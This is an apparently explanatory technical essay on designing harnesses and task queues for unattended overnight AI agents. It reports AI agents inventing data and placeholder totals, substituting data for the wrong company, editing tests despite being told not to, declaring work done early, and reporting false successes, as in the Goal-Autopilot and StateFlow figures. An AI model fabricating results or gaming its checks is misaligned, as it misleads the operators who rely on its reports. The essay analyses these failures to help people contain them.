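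Voting removed about two thirds of the failures, which is useful but far less than it would have removed if the failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. An offline agent that solves a task three times will probably misread an unclear instruction all three times, so the operator can do more by rewriting the instruction before the run than by voting on the answers.

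### Choosing a reviewer

A model from a different family is usually a better reviewer than the one that did the work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy would rise if a system kept only the answers that a reviewing model accepted, using 37 open-weight models and nine kinds of problem. The gain was largest when the reviewer came from another family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

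Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

But the reviewer also has to be good enough to find the mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check advanced mathematics step by step, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and failed to find errors in the work of stronger models. The small open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested made different mistakes from the leading ones, with a correlation of 0.07, but they were right only 66% of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a panel of just GPT, Claude and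 Grok reached 93.3%.

An isolated machine can use only models that somebody has downloaded. Pathak's 128 GB computer probably has room for two models of the size he used, so he could pair his Qwen model with a reviewer of similar strength from another family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to choose the pair. They compressed different models' answers to everyday requests to measure how similar their text patterns were. Pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict, and the study didn't test whether choosing such a pair improves a review.

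The evidence on overnight review is mostly indirect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that none of the papers it covers directly tested having one model review another's code without any outside reference. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviewer models from different companies on the same code, but its design can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

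In task B, a reviewer from another model family might notice that one invoice is in dollars, because the currency is in the file, but it can't find out who caused the €180 difference. In task D, it can check whether the selected backups match the note, but its opinion that the note looks genuine adds almost nothing to the first model's.

In task A, the operator can ask the reviewer for a test that would fail if the fix were wrong, instead of asking whether the fix looks right. The harness can run that test on the old code and the new code and record both results. The reviewer may misunderstand the bug in the same way as the agent, and then its test will miss the fault too. But if the test exposes a real fault, the failing run is better evidence than either model's opinion.

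## What goes wrong when nobody can step in for hours?

An error that the gates, the agent and the reviewer all miss remains until somebody arrives in the morning. By then the agent may have used it in a dozen later tasks or written it into its notes. Other failures only waste time, as when an agent gets stuck at 23:00 and makes no progress before 06:00.

### How one error reaches 17 tasks

Suppose an agent gets each task right with a probability of 97%. If the 40 tasks in its queue have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of wrong results is 40 × 0.03, or 1.2. But if each task starts from the result of the one before, task k is right only if all k tasks so far went right, which has a probability of 0.97^k. The expected number of affected results is then

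$$40-\sum_{k=1}^{40}0.97^k \;=\; 40-\frac{0.97\,(1-0.97^{40})}{0.03}\;\approx\; 17.2$$

The chance of a night with no errors is about 30% whether the tasks are independent or chained, but an early error spoils more results in a chain. A mistake in task 5 spoils 36 results in a chain, compared with one in an independent queue.

| Reliability per task | Wrong results, independent tasks | Affected results, one chain |
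|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 31 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 17 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.8 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to make an encouraging point. If p is the reliability of each step, the number of steps an agent can complete without error with probability s is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 97% accuracy per task, more than half of all chains contain an error by the 23rd task. At 99%, this takes until the 69th task, three times as long.

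The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the agent never repairs an earlier mistake, but agents do repair some. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error without help, and found that it also recovered from 56.8% of later errors, or 76.0% if they were of the same type as the first. The rates for agents in general may be lower, since all of these agents had already recovered once. Small models probably do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made at least one clear error in 79% of its runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and its ability to recover was limited.

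Seventeen is also close to a worst case, because few real queues are a single chain and an affected result isn't always wrong. A draft reply to a customer may still be right if it never mentions the incorrect total. But tasks can also share an error without forming a chain. If all 40 tasks read the same plan, a mistake in it can affect all of them. Anthropic told its planning agent to leave out detailed technical instructions because a wrong detail in the plan could carry over into everything built from it.

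### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

An agent may also become less reliable during a run. Its prompt includes its earlier output, and language models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a history full of the agent's own errors therefore makes another error more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning.

They tested this with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven Qwen and Gemma models in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

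Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's real history with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the new total followed correctly from the old one, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller models did, but they were no better at handling histories that contained errors.

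The exception was a group of Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to previous answers. The leading models now mostly reason this way, so the effect matters most for an operator who runs a small local model with reasoning switched off to save time.

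Asking a model to recheck its previous total at every turn didn't reliably help. The Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning models hardly improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, but this was possible only because each turn in this task depends on just the last total.

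Adding up numbers is very different from office work. To see whether agents fail similarly in practice, Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. The estimates are rough because the researchers searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes and couldn't rerun the tasks with a clean history.

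*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has more recent figures on how errors cluster:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

This jump doesn't prove that the earlier error caused the later one, because a difficult stretch of a task would produce several errors in a row even if the model never saw its own output. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their task by controlling the history the model saw, but nobody has done the same for a night of mixed work. The study did label errors as fresh or inherited, and the fresh ones fell from 58% of all errors in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. When no error message appeared, agents noticed their mistake in only about one run in seven.

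### Wrong notes that later sessions take as fact

An agent that starts each task with an empty context window doesn't see its earlier errors in the prompt, but it still sees its notes. If it writes "this supplier invoices in euros" during one task, a later session has no record of how it reached that conclusion and will usually use it without checking.

Notes can also change as the agent condenses them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored notes through repeated rewriting and found that dates shifted and plans were recorded as events. In one example, a woman's plan for an academy became a note saying that she was already building it. In task D, the same kind of error could turn "the owner will probably agree" into "the owner agreed".

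When the same study replaced a correct note with a distorted one, the failure rate on questions that depended on it rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. These figures apply when the agent retrieves the note and has no better source. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distortions in a model's memory and let it continue, and the failure rate rose by 43 points. About 80% of the distorted records remained at the end, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them.

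The model was poor at tracing these failures. When it wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases. When it was told, it mostly blamed the step where it wrote the answer, because the record it had cited seemed to support that answer. The experiment used only one mid-sized model and 20 scenarios, but any reviewer who compares an answer only with the agent's notes could be misled in the same way.

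Better search doesn't solve the problem. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a note that Alice graduated in 2015, when the year in the original conversation was 2012. The false note is as recent and relevant as a true one would be, so a good search tool will find it and put it in the prompt. Only a comparison with the original text would show that it is wrong.

Errors can build up when an agent both reads and writes its own memory. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which the memory started with some false records and the agent wrote every later record from what it had read. The share of false records reached 99% without any attacker. The set-up was artificial, so the result shows how far the process can go but is little evidence of how often it happens.

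General lessons are especially risky because an agent applies them to many tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studied agents that turn past runs into stored guidance, then learn from the runs that follow it. This process can repeat an error from task to task. An agent that kept the records of its runs, but wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it, succeeded more often on new tasks at a lower cost.

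### Retrying a step that can't work

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read through 900 recorded runs in which agents created folders, copied lines from text files, analysed spreadsheets and queried databases. None of the tasks needed the internet, so the study is unusually good evidence about offline work. Three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, attempted each of ten tasks 30 times. All three were released in 2025 and ran without a separate reasoning phase.

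In one run, Granite had to create a folder and two empty files. It left out the closing brace of its tool call, so the harness returned an error saying the call wasn't valid JSON, the text format that tool calls use. Granite tried 19 more times, either repeating the call unchanged or altering parts that were already correct. About halfway through, it switched to another tool and left out the same brace. The run ended only because the harness had a 20-round limit.

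Granite completed the other 29 runs of this task. A single case can't establish how often such loops happen, but if one run in 30 is typical, there is about a 74% chance of at least one in a night of 40 similar tasks. On a slightly harder task, copying two lines out of a long file, Granite recovered from a faulty tool call in a couple of runs and did not in six.

A retry makes sense if the cause may have gone away, as when another program has briefly locked a file. Retrying doesn't fix a missing brace or a missing connection, which is why Lee's agents wasted so much time on downloads. Each attempt also adds another copy of the failed call to the prompt. If self-conditioning affects tool calls as it affects sums, these copies make it harder for the agent to leave the loop, though Roig didn't test this.

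DeepSeek V3.1 also made mistakes, but it usually found the cause and changed its approach. Roig attributes this to training on agent tasks, since the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture but scored 59.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 92.2% for V3.1. V3 did about as well as Granite, a much smaller model that scored 58.5%.

An agent can get stuck in a loop even when every step succeeds. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The instruction didn't say when to stop. People were watching, and after several days of adjustments they limited the agent to unread messages. An offline agent can't send email, but it could just as easily draft the same reply 30 times.

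### Invented data and stand-ins

When an agent lacks something it needs, it may supply a substitute. In Roig's spreadsheet tasks, Granite often tried to open the files with a database tool that couldn't read them. In some runs it kept using that tool, created new database tables, filled them with a few made-up rows and calculated its answer from those.

In another run, such a number ended up in the finished file. Granite was supposed to calculate the total value of orders in a region. It ran a line of Python that added 123.45 and 67.89, which look like placeholders because their digits run from 1 to 9. The line failed because of a formatting error. Granite then successfully ran a test program that printed "Hello World", and wrote 191.34, the sum of those two figures, into the answer file as the regional total. The file was in the right format and contained a believable amount, so a format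 check would have passed it.

Stronger models make subtler substitutions. When asked about a company that wasn't in the database, DeepSeek sometimes reported the figures for a company with a similar name. At other times it dropped the company from the query and reported the figures for all companies together. It often mentioned the substitution in its working text, but anyone who opened only the answer file would have seen an ordinary number.

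A short hint raised DeepSeek's success rate from 53% to 87.5%, with 240 runs of each version. It told the model to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. The comparison doesn't show how much each piece of advice helped, but confusion over missing companies almost disappeared. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint didn't mention. Operators can therefore prevent the substitutions they think of in advance. In a real company, "not found" would be a better answer to ask for than 0, because somebody may mistake a zero for an actual result.

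Agents occasionally make the opposite mistake. In four runs, Granite left the answer empty and reported that the database lacked a necessary table, although the tables it needed were there. This does much less harm than the invented total, because a person who reads the explanation can correct the mistake in a minute.

### Finishing early near the context limit

Some models start to wrap up their work as they approach what they take to be the limit of their context window. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". An agent with 200 files to convert might convert 140, write a tidy summary and stop.

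Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this habit so strongly that compaction didn't stop it, since an agent can still act afterwards as if space were running out. Anthropic's harness cleared the whole context window and started a fresh agent, which read a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This solved the problem but took extra time and tokens. The work also depended on that file, because the new agent knew nothing else about what had happened.

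The habit largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the resets and ran a whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic was describing its own models and published no rates, so this doesn't show that other models have lost the habit. A local model may also have a smaller context window, which was 32,000 tokens in Roig's tests, and reach the limit earlier in the night. If a task has countable parts, a program can at least compare the number finished with the total, such as 140 with 200.

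### A setting that changed on every save

A run can go wrong even when the agent follows its instructions and every program finishes normally. A developer's account published by O'Reilly describes an agent that spent a night improving the training of a small AI model. It could edit one file, and each experiment had five minutes to run. The agent kept each change that improved the result and undid the others. By morning it had run 40 experiments and kept nine changes, which together reduced the model's error measure by 5.9%.

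Experiments 30 to 38 brought no improvement. The developer read the logs and found that a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, was changing a setting called the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent checked the changes recorded in its version history, not the file that ran. There was no error message, and the results remained plausible.

The developer estimates the loss at about four hours of computing time. That must include a lot of time between experiments, because 40 experiments of five minutes take only 3 hours 20 minutes. The linter also may not have caused the plateau, since good ideas tend to run out anyway. But every affected result came from a setting the agent hadn't chosen, and the agent based its next ideas on those results. Checking the file's hash immediately before each experiment would have exposed the change.

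The same developer had earlier asked agents to improve 15 sets of instructions for other agents. The agents changed 13 and made three of those worse in ways that were easy to miss. One agent removed the step of asking the user a question because nobody had documented why it was there. The developer caught all three in a manual review.

### Wu's 22 silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed record of such failures. It describes a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, runs on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, write summaries and send the results to Wu's phone. The system has 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour. It is connected to the internet, so it isn't an offline agent, but its jobs run unattended and most of its failures involved local files, permissions and schedules.

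Wu studied silent failures, in which the error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026 there were 22 incidents that reached the live system, stayed hidden for a time and ended with a full written analysis. They contained at least 28 separate silent failures. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| What happened | Incidents | Example |
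|---|---|---|
| Correct code behaved differently on the live machine | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A malformed character stopped a monitoring script for 7 days |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Software swallowed an error or removed its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached Wu as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
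| The system turned an error into a false statement | 4 | A summary reported a crisis that didn't exist |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because it wasn't in the schedule |

Wu calls the false statements "fail-plausible" and considers them the most dangerous. The invented crisis began when a malformed character in a web page cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A program printed the error message to the channel that carried its normal results, so the next program stored it as data. Another model, instructed to find common themes in a collection of these messages, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to Wu as a routine report. Every program had run as written. A change of a few characters fixed the problem by sending error messages to a separate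 channel.

In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were part of the conversation. Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. On another day, a model read a list of recent research papers and announced a software release that had never happened. In the remaining case, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and an ordinary script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review and recorded that a model had written it. Nobody noticed for weeks.

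By Wu's account, the delays before discovery ranged from 13 hours to 60 days, though the paper also describes a nine-hour outage that three alarms failed to report. The 13-hour case started when the agent saved a note saying "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary filename, but the surrounding software reserved the file for instructions, and any text in it made the model answer every message with a fixed code meaning that nothing needed attention. The software removed this code before sending, so Wu's messages got no reply.

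The 60-day case was a backup to an external drive. macOS had denied both scheduled jobs and the diagnostic tools access to the drive. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log. An offline agent can easily mistake missing access for normal operation, because its list of errors is empty both when there were no errors and when it had no permission to read them.

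People found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at what the system produced. Wu noticed, for example, that a summary seemed shallow or that a report hadn't arrived. The automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure they caught at once didn't count as silent. Wu also admits to being an unusually attentive operator. Even so, the result is worrying for overnight work, because nobody looks at the output until morning.

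Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's regular audits could have prevented them. The audits would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audits would block a recurrence of 13 of the 15.

The audits may have prevented some incidents despite the 0%, because a prevented incident would not have been on the list. The 87% includes incidents whose recurrence the new checks would only partly block, and it depends on the judgement of the people who built the checks. The contrast is still believable, since it is much easier to write a check for a known fault than for one nobody has imagined. Wu also found 67 checks that had never worked, because they had run an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this after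 deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed.

The study is an owner's account of one system over eight weeks. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents with no independent check, and Claude drafted the paper. Wu has published all 22 analyses, so others can examine them. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. The list also omits failures that were still hidden in June, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

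### Remote Agent: a program that hung far from help

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft millions of miles from Earth. Remote Agent, which wasn't a language model, had one component that made plans, another that diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, that sent commands to the spacecraft. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which developed the program with NASA's Ames Research Center, describes in *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* what was supposed to happen if something broke. The Executive would try a quick fix, then request a new plan. If the problem was too serious, the software would wait for help from Earth.

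*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May at 11:04 Pacific time and completed 70% of its objectives. At 7:00 on Tuesday, the ground team noticed that a command hadn't gone out as expected. Remote Agent had failed to shut down the ion engine, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999), which reprints JPL's notice. The Executive had stopped, but the other components and the spacecraft were healthy.

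The cause was a deadlock. Two parts of the Executive ran at the same time, and each was waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One part had checked for new information, found none, and started to wait. If the signal arrived between the check and the wait, the program missed it and waited for a signal that had already come. The programmers should have made the check and the wait a single step that nothing could interrupt.

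This hang was hard for the system to handle on its own because it stopped the component that was supposed to respond to problems. It produced no error message. The ground team noticed because it knew when the engine should have stopped. An overnight agent waiting for a reply from a stuck program would look much the same as one busy with a long task.

The team stopped the experiment and found the fault by late Tuesday afternoon. The engineers wrote a repair but decided not to send it, because they hadn't tested it enough and thought the fault very unlikely to recur. On Friday, the team ran a new six-hour scenario that covered the remaining objectives. JPL reported the official result in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

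More than 300 hours of ground testing had not triggered the deadlock, which needed very precise timing. But two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same error pattern in another part of the Executive, using a program that works through every possible order of events. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Wu corrected a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others.

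## How should the task queue be built so that errors stay contained?

In most of the failures above, the damage came after the first mistake, when a later step used a bad result or nothing made the agent stop. A well-built task queue limits that damage with precautions programmers have long used for unattended jobs. It also lets only the harness mark a task as done, and only after the task's gate has run and passed, a precaution that matters especially for agents.

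### The parts of the queue

The queue can be a single file. For each task, it holds the instruction, the status, the gate, the number of attempts so far and the earlier tasks whose results the task needs. The agent should not be able to edit this file, for the same reason that it should not be able to edit the tests that check its work.

If the machine crashes while the harness is saving the queue, part of the file may be lost. Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it, as Goal-Autopilot does, prevents this if the harness flushes the new file to disk before renaming it. Programmers call this an atomic write because other programs see either the complete old queue or the complete new one. In 12 of Deng's 1,050 test runs of Goal-Autopilot, however, the file ended up unreadable because something had read it during a write. Renaming should prevent that, so part of the set-up was probably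 still writing to the file directly.

After a crash, the harness often can't determine whether the last step finished. The simplest remedy is to make every step safe to repeat, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For example, repeating "add €180 to the total" would add the amount twice, so the step can be written as "set the total to €48,310" instead. Likewise, an agent that rewrites a whole file avoids the duplicate rows that appending would create on a second run.

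A hung agent needs a different remedy, because it never crashes. When the harness hands out a task, it records a lease, a deadline by which the agent must finish or show progress. When the lease runs out, the harness kills the process and returns the task to the queue. It can do this without diagnosing the fault, which is useful because different faults can look identical from outside. When Anthropic kept all the parts of its hosted agents in one container, its engineers couldn't tell a bug in the harness from a lost network packet or a dead container. Individual commands also need timeouts, such as two minutes for a test that normally takes 20 seconds.

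Sometimes the first process is only slow and delivers its result after the harness has given the task to another process. Each lease should therefore have a number, and the harness should accept only results that carry the latest number for that task.

A retry limit stops an agent like Granite from repeating the same broken tool call all night. It also limits how many wrong results get past an imperfect gate. In the earlier example of 40 tasks, where ten attempts per task left 14% of the accepted results wrong, three attempts would leave about 6%. The harness should add one to a task's attempt count before each attempt begins. Otherwise, a task that crashes the machine will restart with the same count each time and may keep crashing it until morning.

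Version control software, usually git, stores successive states of a set of files, so a person can undo a bad result. If the harness commits (saves a state) after every task, a person can inspect or remove the work of task 12 without searching through the other 39. Removing it is harder if later tasks changed the same lines. Git restores only the files it tracks, so a task that edits a database or a system setting needs a separate backup.

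The last part is the outbox, a folder for actions that affect people or systems outside the machine, such as emails and payments. In task E, the agent saves the exact reply and the recipient's address there. A separate program sends the reply only after the machine is connected and a person has approved that exact text. Without the approval requirement, a laptop that reconnected at 03:00 would send drafts that nobody had read.

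The agent should have no other way to send anything. Anthropic keeps access tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them, and the mail password can likewise stay with the sending program. In later tasks, the agent must treat the reply as a draft, since nobody has sent it. The deletion in task D can wait in the outbox too because, although it needs no connection, nobody can undo it.

The sending program may also crash after it sends something but before it records that it did. Each entry therefore needs a fixed identifier, which lets a bank that supports such identifiers ignore a repeated payment request. Ordinary email has no dependable equivalent, so somebody should check the sent folder before trying again.

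### A restart in the middle of task B

Suppose the agent has 210 invoices to match with the ledger. It works in batches of 50 and saves each finished batch as a separate file. The harness starts the task at 00:10 with a lease until 00:40. At 00:19, after 130 invoices, the power fails. When the machine restarts, the harness reads the queue and deals with what it finds:

| On disk after the restart | What the harness does |
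|---|---|
| Task A, marked done, with its commit | Leaves it alone |
| Task B, marked running, attempt 1 | Cancels the lease and starts attempt 2 |
| The hashes of the invoice file and the ledger from 00:10 | Compares them with the files again |
| Finished match files for invoices 1 to 100 | Keeps them |
| A temporary file with matches for invoices 101 to 130 | Deletes it, and the agent starts again at invoice 101 |
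| A draft question to the supplier about the €180, in the outbox | Keeps it |

The harness doesn't have to wait for the lease to expire, because the restart killed every process on the machine. The agent repeats 30 matches, which takes a few minutes. If it drafts the question to the supplier again, the new draft replaces the old one, because the file's name comes from the invoice number. The gate then runs on all 210 invoices, including the 100 from before the crash.

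The crash also destroys anything the agent had noticed but not saved. If it had worked out at invoice 60 that one supplier bills in dollars, the new session has to work that out again. Anthropic's hosted service loses less, because a replacement harness can read the session log, which is stored separately, and resume from the last event. But the log can't show how far a command had got when the power failed, so the steps still have to be safe to repeat.

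The harness should finish each task by saving the result first and then the status. If it crashes between the two writes, the finished task is still marked as running, and the harness only has to run the gate again. In the opposite order, the same crash would leave a task marked done with no result, a false success caused by the harness itself.

### Anthropic's progress file and feature list

A large project needs more than a list of separate jobs, because one piece of work may span dozens of context windows. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a short request, the agent failed in two ways. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature,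 so in the next session it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already existed and declare the whole job done.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt from all the others. This session, the initializer, writes a start-up script and a progress file called `claude-progress.txt`, and makes the first git commit. It also expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai copy. Each entry has a description (such as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation"), test steps, and a `passes` field that starts as `false`. Later sessions read the progress file and the git history, make some progress, and leave the code tidy enough for the next session to start on a new feature.

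Every feature starts as failing, so if an agent stops early, the features it didn't reach are still marked `false`. A program can count those entries regardless of what the agent claims in its closing message, but it will miss any feature that the initializer left off the list.

The agent may change only the `passes` field, and only after testing the feature from start to finish, as Knowledge Atlas' *Feature Tracking* explains. It may not delete or reword entries. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the agent tested its work with tools such as Puppeteer, which controls a browser.

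This protection is weaker than it looks. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but AI Engineer (2026) notes that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. The ban on editing entries is only an instruction, and some agents in *ImpossibleBench* edited tests despite being told not to. The agent also sets `passes` itself, so if it skips the test, the value reflects only the agent's judgment.

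Teaching material from WalkingLabs describes a stricter version called "pass-state gating". The agent can only request verification, while the harness runs the test command and controls whether the status changes. This design is better for unsupervised overnight work. The same material advises keeping one feature active at a time and making each small enough to finish in one session. For example, "User can add items to cart" is about the right size, but "Implement the shopping cart" is too broad.

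Agents should trust the progress file less than the feature list. The agent writes the progress file freely, so it can contain mistakes that later sessions take as fact. A new session can use it to find its way around the project, but should get the status of each feature from the feature list.

Newer models may need less of this structure. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into single features but kept the planning step because the agent built a less complete application without it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared 176 combinations of model and harness settings on two coding benchmarks. Planning made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger ones it mainly reduced the cost. Operators of small local models therefore have the most to gain from a detailed list. Neither result is about how far errors spread, so even a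 strong model's queue should record which gates have passed.

### How Goal-Autopilot works

Deng's single-author preprint takes the gate rule further than Anthropic did. In Goal-Autopilot, a model first turns the goal into a plan with a fixed order of steps. Each step has a gate (a command that the harness can run), a retry limit and a short list of known fixes. One file stores the plan, the current position, the number of attempts and the history. Deng calls this a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules.

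A scheduler then advances the plan one "tick" at a time:

1. It starts a new model session, which reads the stored file and nothing from earlier sessions.
2. The session does one piece of work. If the work takes longer than a tick, it runs in the background and later ticks check on it.
3. The harness runs the gate and records the actual result.
4. If the gate passed, the plan moves to the next step. If it failed, the agent applies a known fix or tries something else that is easy to undo. At the retry limit, the harness records the failure.
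5. The harness saves the file atomically, commits it and ends the session.

A crash in the middle of a tick leaves the stored file unchanged, and the next tick tries again. But a half-finished edit to the agent's own work stays on disk, so Deng's conclusion that every tick is safe to repeat is true only of the stored file. The agent's work also has to be safe to repeat.

Fresh sessions also keep the prompts short. If the stored file never exceeds c tokens, a run of T ticks reads at most cT tokens of state. An agent that keeps its whole conversation, and adds a tokens at every step, reads

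$$a + 2a + \dots + Ta = \frac{aT(T+1)}{2}$$

Over 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, rereading a 4,000-token state file at every step takes 800,000 tokens in total, compared with about 20 million for rereading the full transcript. The saving depends on the file staying small, and the file includes the history, so the harness has to keep older entries out of the prompt.

### The theorem and its weak point

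Deng proves that Goal-Autopilot can't report a false success if three assumptions hold. Let G be the goal, and let g_s be the condition that the gate of step s is meant to test.

- **Gate soundness (A1).** If the gate of step s passes, then g_s is true. A gate may reject good work, but it never passes bad work.
- **Floor enforcement (A2).** A run can reach "done" only through gates that actually ran and passed.
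- **Plan coverage (A3).** The conditions on the path to "done" together imply the goal:

$$\bigwedge_{s\,\in\,\text{path}} g_s \;\Rightarrow\; G$$

To prove this, suppose a run ends as "done". By A2, every gate on its path ran and passed, so by A1, every condition g_s on that path is true. By A3, those conditions together imply G, so the goal has been met.

This doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which is the main attraction of the approach. The proof also depends on each condition staying true after its gate has passed. If step 2 passes a test for reading quotation marks and step 5 rewrites the same code, the test result from step 2 is out of date. The harness can fix this with little extra work by running all the gates again just before it marks the goal as done.

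A2 is a property of the harness's ordinary code, which a programmer can inspect. A3 is much harder to establish because a model writes the plan, and the guarantee extends only as far as the plan covers the goal. In task B, if the plan's only gate compared the totals, the invented €180 "adjustment" would pass even though A1 and A2 both hold.

This happened in Deng's trials with a weak model. One goal was to create a program called `hello.py` and a passing test for it. The model's plan referred to `hellopy.py` and had three gates, which checked that the file existed, was executable and ran. None of them checked for the passing test. The agent created the misnamed file, passed all three gates and reached "done" by following the rules correctly.

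For this model, the planning step made the results worse. On the same seven tasks, Goal-Autopilot reported five as done, but three of those were false successes. A plain agent loop with the same model solved six. On the seventh, the loop produced no program, but the harness recorded success because the process had ended normally. Deng attributes that case to the harness, though an operator would still have found a false "done" in the morning.

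Deng then added an audit of the plan before any work starts. A script of about 60 lines checks that the plan mentions every Python filename in the goal. If the goal mentions tests or rejecting bad input, the plan must do the same. If the plan passes these checks, a language model compares it with the goal to look for missing requirements. The script alone would have blocked all three bad plans. But it only matches words, so it can pass a plan that tests the wrong thing, and Deng accepts that this risk remains.

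### What the 3,150 runs found

Deng's largest experiment used 70 coding tasks. Twenty were small exercises in which an obvious solution is wrong, and 50 were real problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Three models attempted each task five times with each of three systems, Goal-Autopilot, Reflexion and StateFlow, for 1,050 runs per system. Reflexion has the agent criticise its work and try again. StateFlow moves through fixed states, as Goal-Autopilot does, but doesn't require a gate to pass before it reaches "done". Each run had a ten-minute limit and was scored with hidden tests.

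| | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and reported as done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct but not reported as done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| No correct result and no claim of one | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False successes as a share of all runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| False successes as a share of "done" reports | 11% | 48% | 47% |

Deng gives 85 for the first Goal-Autopilot figure, but the column would then add up to 1,055. The success rates elsewhere in the paper imply 80.

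The 0.95% is easy to misread because someone who opens the results in the morning looks at the tasks marked done, and 11% of those were wrong. That is still far better than nearly half. On the 50 real problems, though, Goal-Autopilot reported "done" five times in 750 runs and was wrong every time, while StateFlow made 253 false claims.

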